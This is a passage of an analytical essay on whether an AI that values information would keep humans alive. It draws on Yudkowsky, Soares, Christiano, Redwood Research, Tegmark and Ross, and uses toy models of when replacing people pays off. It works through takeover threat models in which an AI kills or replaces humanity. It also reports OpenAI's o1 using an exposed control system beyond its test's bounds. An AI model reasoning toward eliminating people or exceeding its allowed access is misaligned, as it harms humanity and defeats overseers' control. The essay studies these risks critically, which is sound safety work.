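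The AI may also have to give up more for the gap than the simple fraction suggests. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so it is hard to keep a gap lined up with the planet. The collectors' waste heat could also overheat the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. A permanent slot around a whole shell, wide enough to let sunlight reach the Earth in every season, would give up about one part in 23,000 of the light. That is still a small share, but it is nearly 100,000 times the simple fraction.

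On LessWrong, where the same essay is titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. One noted that he has given roughly $100 million to charity. Another suggested a better analogy, in which a tycoon takes over your company when it makes $77 a year and builds it up until it makes $170 billion. You then ask to keep your $77, and most people would agree because you already had it. A third compared the Earth to a national park, and someone replied that countries tend to put parks where the land is worth little.

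These are good objections to the analogy, but they rely on the tycoon's ordinary decency. Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, so whether he spends it depends on whether he wants the thing, and hardly at all on the size of his fortune.

Trade could also protect people, as some have hoped, but only if they produced more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the better country one hour of work in 26 and the other five in 50. But Ricardo's law assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but many owners found that the horses' work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

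The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a stronger reply in the comments on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for human survival could outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks that most minds have messy preferences and that an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilization that built it.

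Soares answers that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared slightly about something like humanity might build an improved imitation of it. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature beyond recognition.

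Even a real preference for keeping people can fail to protect them. Redwood Research notes that an AI in a hurry might not accept a month's delay, and that several AIs racing one another might be unable to wait that long. Overall, it guesses that if misaligned AIs took power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. It describes these notes as low-effort and very speculative.

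Christiano's argument is persuasive for an AI with many different wants, one of which concerns people, but much less so for an AI that wants only information. Such an AI would have the same kind of reason to value whatever it could build in people's place. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, so an AI could gain by removing them even if it had no use for the sunlight they use.

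### A stock, a flow and a rival use

A small model shows how this comparison works. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that humanity holds a stock of S units of information that exists nowhere else, and produces f new units each year. The AI can copy the whole stock once, at a cost of c units. If it replaced people with machines, the same land, energy and materials would yield r units a year. Over T years, the AI's total is

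- S + fT if it keeps people,
- S − c + rT if it scans people and then replaces them,
- rT if it replaces them at once.

The table uses a scanning cost of 10 and a period of 1,000 years.

| Stock S | People's yearly output f | Machines' yearly output r | Keep | Scan, then replace | Replace at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 6,000 | 3,990 | 3,000 | Keep |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 4,000 | 5,990 | 5,000 | Scan, then replace |
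| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3,005 | 4,995 | 5,000 | Replace at once |

The stock, S, appears in both totals, so it doesn't affect whether the AI keeps people or scans and replaces them. Keeping them is better only if f + c/T is greater than r. Here c/T is 0.01, so the AI replaces people once machines produce over 0.01 units a year more than people do. The size of the stock affects only whether the AI copies people first. Their being unique and irreplaceable therefore gives the AI a reason to preserve the information in them, but no reason to keep the people once it has a copy.

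This assumes the AI can copy the stock. If it can't, it keeps people when S is greater than (r − f)T. In the second row, machines produce two more units a year than people do, so the stock of 1,000 would protect people from an AI that planned 400 years ahead. An AI that planned 1,000 years ahead would still replace them, because the extra output over that time would be worth twice as much as the lost stock.

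People's output may also fall as the AI learns to predict them. If it started at 100 times the machines' output and fell by 5% a year, people would lose their advantage after about 90 years. Anyone who expects human creativity to keep people safe therefore has to argue that people will keep surprising the AI indefinitely, and with fewer resources than machines would need.

So far the model has assumed that an AI keeps either everyone or no one, but it could keep some people and replace the rest. People overlap in what they know and do, so doubling their number less than doubles the information they produce. Suppose N people produce 100,000 × √N units of information a year, while machines produce one unit a year from each person's share of resources.

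| People kept | Output of people (billions) | Output of machines (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 2.5 billion | 5.0 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The AI does best here if it replaces 5.5 billion people with machines, even though humanity as a whole outproduces the machines. The last person to join a population of eight billion adds only about 0.56 units a year, while a machine in that person's place would add one. Showing that humanity is more interesting than its replacement therefore doesn't show that an AI would keep everyone. Vidal and Delahaye mention Noah's ark as an early example of preserving complexity, but everyone outside a single family drowned, and the ark held only two of most animals.

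Objectives with a very large r are easy to find. A machine that encrypts trivial data and later reveals the key would give Schmidhuber's agent more compression progress than people could. For logical depth, according to a comment on *Depth based supercontroller objectives take 2*, human brains compute very inefficiently, so the best way to get a high score probably doesn't involve them. Human empowerment, however, counts only humans' options, so r is zero unless the AI alters people or stretches the definition of "human".

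An AI that kept people would still choose the conditions in which they produced the most of what it valued, even if those conditions made them suffer, as with Scott Alexander's control group. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that an AI interested in us as history might keep only our preserved brains, or a file recording where our atoms used to be.

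### Tegmark's argument and goals that only preserve

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark argued that people would have no place in the best outcome for almost any exactly defined goal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence could shape the whole future of the universe, so a complete goal for it would have to rank every possible arrangement of particles.
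2. Words such as "good", "interesting" and "meaningful" come from human evolution, and an AI may find that they have no exact definition.
3. The goals that are certain to stay well defined are physical quantities, such as entropy or the amount of computation the universe could perform.
4. Humans are a historical accident, and do not seem to be the best arrangement of matter for any such quantity.
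5. A superintelligence with an exactly defined goal could therefore do better by eliminating us.

Tegmark illustrates the second step with an AI whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls, and its goal no longer means anything. But an AI may not need an exact definition of its goal, just as doctors promote health without being able to define it in terms of particles.

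The fourth step is a plausible judgement rather than a theorem. The particles in the universe could be arranged in more than a googolplex ways, and hardly any of those arrangements contain people. Tegmark lists several physical goals close to those in the table, including an AI's ability to predict the future, the computing capacity of the universe, and integrated information, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of consciousness.

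One goal on Tegmark's list is also a counterexample to the fourth step. It is to maximize the fraction of matter in the form of a particular organism, "say humans". The best outcome for that goal would contain an enormous number of people, probably packed together and barely alive. A physical goal can therefore specify human bodies, but a good life is much harder to specify. Tegmark recognizes this difficulty when he asks whether ten billion people in unbearable pain would be better than nine billion happy ones, as they might be for an AI that only maximized consciousness.

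His argument is much weaker against a goal of preserving what already exists. Someone could tell an AI to preserve whatever was on Earth on a certain date. Even if humans are a historical accident, that goal would include them because they were on Earth on that date.

What happens to people then depends on what the AI has to preserve. If it has to preserve the exact arrangement of matter, it must freeze people, since living bodies change all the time. If it has to preserve the information in that arrangement, it can make a copy and discard the original. It needs living people only if it has to preserve human life as a continuing process, and then its designers have to say which changes count as continuing that process, which is Tegmark's problem of definition again. People have children, move, quarrel and die, and an AI that prevented all this would not be preserving human life as we know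 it.

Preserving can also turn into maximizing. Suppose a vault of records has one chance in a thousand of being destroyed. Keeping copies in a second, independent vault cuts the chance of losing everything to one in a million, and a third cuts it to one in a billion. An AI that wanted to make the records as safe as possible would always have a reason to build another vault, and to use the Sun's energy to guard them all. It might also see people as a danger to the vaults.

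Preserving is still a safer goal than maximizing, because it gives the AI less reason to replace people with something better. But the protection comes from choosing to preserve human life as a continuing process, and someone who valued only information would have no reason to prefer that to a complete archive.

### Diminishing returns

Another repair is to make each additional unit of information worth less than the one before. The obvious way to do this, having the AI value the logarithm of the total amount of information, would not protect people. The AI would be less willing to gamble, but it would still prefer the largest total, because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

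Diminishing returns help if the AI counts people separately. Let h be the share of its resources that it spends on people, m the share it spends on everything else, and w a small weight on people. The AI could maximize either of these:

- wh + (1 − w)m
- w log h + (1 − w) log m

With the first formula, the AI gives people none of its resources whenever w is less than a half. With the second, it gives them the fraction w, because the first small amount it gives them is worth a great deal. If w is one billionth, people get a billionth of its resources, which is about twice the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about which formula a real AI would resemble.

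Here, the separate term for people protects them, and the AI's designers have to include it. An AI that valued variety in general might divide information into categories of its own choosing and give each an equal share. If it recognized more than 2.2 billion categories, humanity's share would be less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a superintelligence telling people that if it gave them the Earth, every earlier generation of AI would want an Earth too.

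A small share of the AI's resources might also preserve less than people hope. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people in a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and that keeping them only as computer simulations would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has.

A related idea is an AI that stops when it has enough information. Yudkowsky objects that building a second AI without that limit would also satisfy the first one's goal, and might be the easiest way to do so. He also expects companies to train AIs to be persistent, because persistent AIs solve more problems. OpenAI's o1 model persisted in a 2024 security test when the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. It searched the network, found a control system that someone had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the answer.

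That incident shows an AI persisting at a task it was given, not wanting unlimited resources, so a goal with a limit may still be worth trying. But once the AI reached that limit, the goal would no longer give it a reason to protect people or to replace them.

### Rules against harm

Designers could also forbid the AI to kill, imprison or coerce anyone, however much information doing so would gain. Philosophers call such a rule a *side constraint*, because it limits how an agent may pursue its goal without being part of the goal. This constraint would prevent the AI from scanning and replacing people, whatever the values of S, f and r, whereas a maximizer with no constraints would do so whenever machines produced slightly more information.

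A rule against destroying information doesn't necessarily protect people. *Value Theory* mentions a special duty not to destroy knowledge, but an AI could obey it by copying what someone knew before killing them. To protect the person, the rule has to mention the person, and the protection then doesn't come from the value of information.

Such rules are hard to write. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would freeze the Earth without attacking anybody, so a rule against deliberate killing might not stop it. A rule against any action that raises anyone's risk of death would stop it, but would also forbid building a road. The designers would need a rule between these two. They would also have to forbid the AI to build machines without the rule, or it could get around the rule as easily as an AI with a limited goal could get around its limit.

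A further rule could require the AI to let people switch it off or change its goals. This would be the most useful rule to get right, because it would let people repair mistakes in the others. But Tegmark suggests that an AI that came to understand itself might disregard the protections its designers gave it. He compares this to people using contraceptives even though they know evolution shaped them to reproduce, because they care about their own feelings and not about spreading their genes.

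### Information as one good among several

The last repair is to give the AI other things to value besides information. *Proposal*, the LessWrong post on depth relative to human history, intended its formula only to keep humanity in existence, and suggested combining it with other functions to make the future good.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross worked out a more complete view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He recognized four intrinsic goods: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue. He defended knowledge by comparing two worlds with equal amounts of the other goods. He thought the world whose people understood the laws of nature much better would be the better one.

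Ross's view gives knowledge intrinsic value without making it the only thing that matters. He also thought that a universe without minds would contain nothing good, so records that nobody would ever read would be worthless in themselves. An AI that accepted this view could not treat an archive as a substitute for living people.

But the minds that Ross's goods require don't have to be human. If machines could be virtuous, happy and wise with fewer resources than people need, an AI that maximized the four goods together would replace people with such machines. Adding more goods to the sum changes which replacement is best, but it doesn't give humans special protection.

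Ross's duties protect people better. He held that we have duties to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours and avoid injuring others, as well as to promote good results. Each duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross thought the duty not to injure was normally stricter than the duty to help, and that we generally should not kill one person to keep another alive. An AI would owe the duty to return favours to the people who built it, and could not fulfil that duty by creating better people.

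Ross did not rank these duties in a fixed order, so an agent has to judge which matters most in each case. Callicott tried to settle such conflicts with two priority rules, but still seemed to rely on a prior conviction that human lives come first. An AI would also need that conviction, or good enough judgement to reach it.

If the AI accepted duties not to injure people and to keep its commitments to them, knowledge could safely be one of its goals. It might build great libraries and send telescopes to distant stars, but still refuse an experiment that would hurt someone. People's protection would come from those duties, which would work equally well if the AI placed no value on information.
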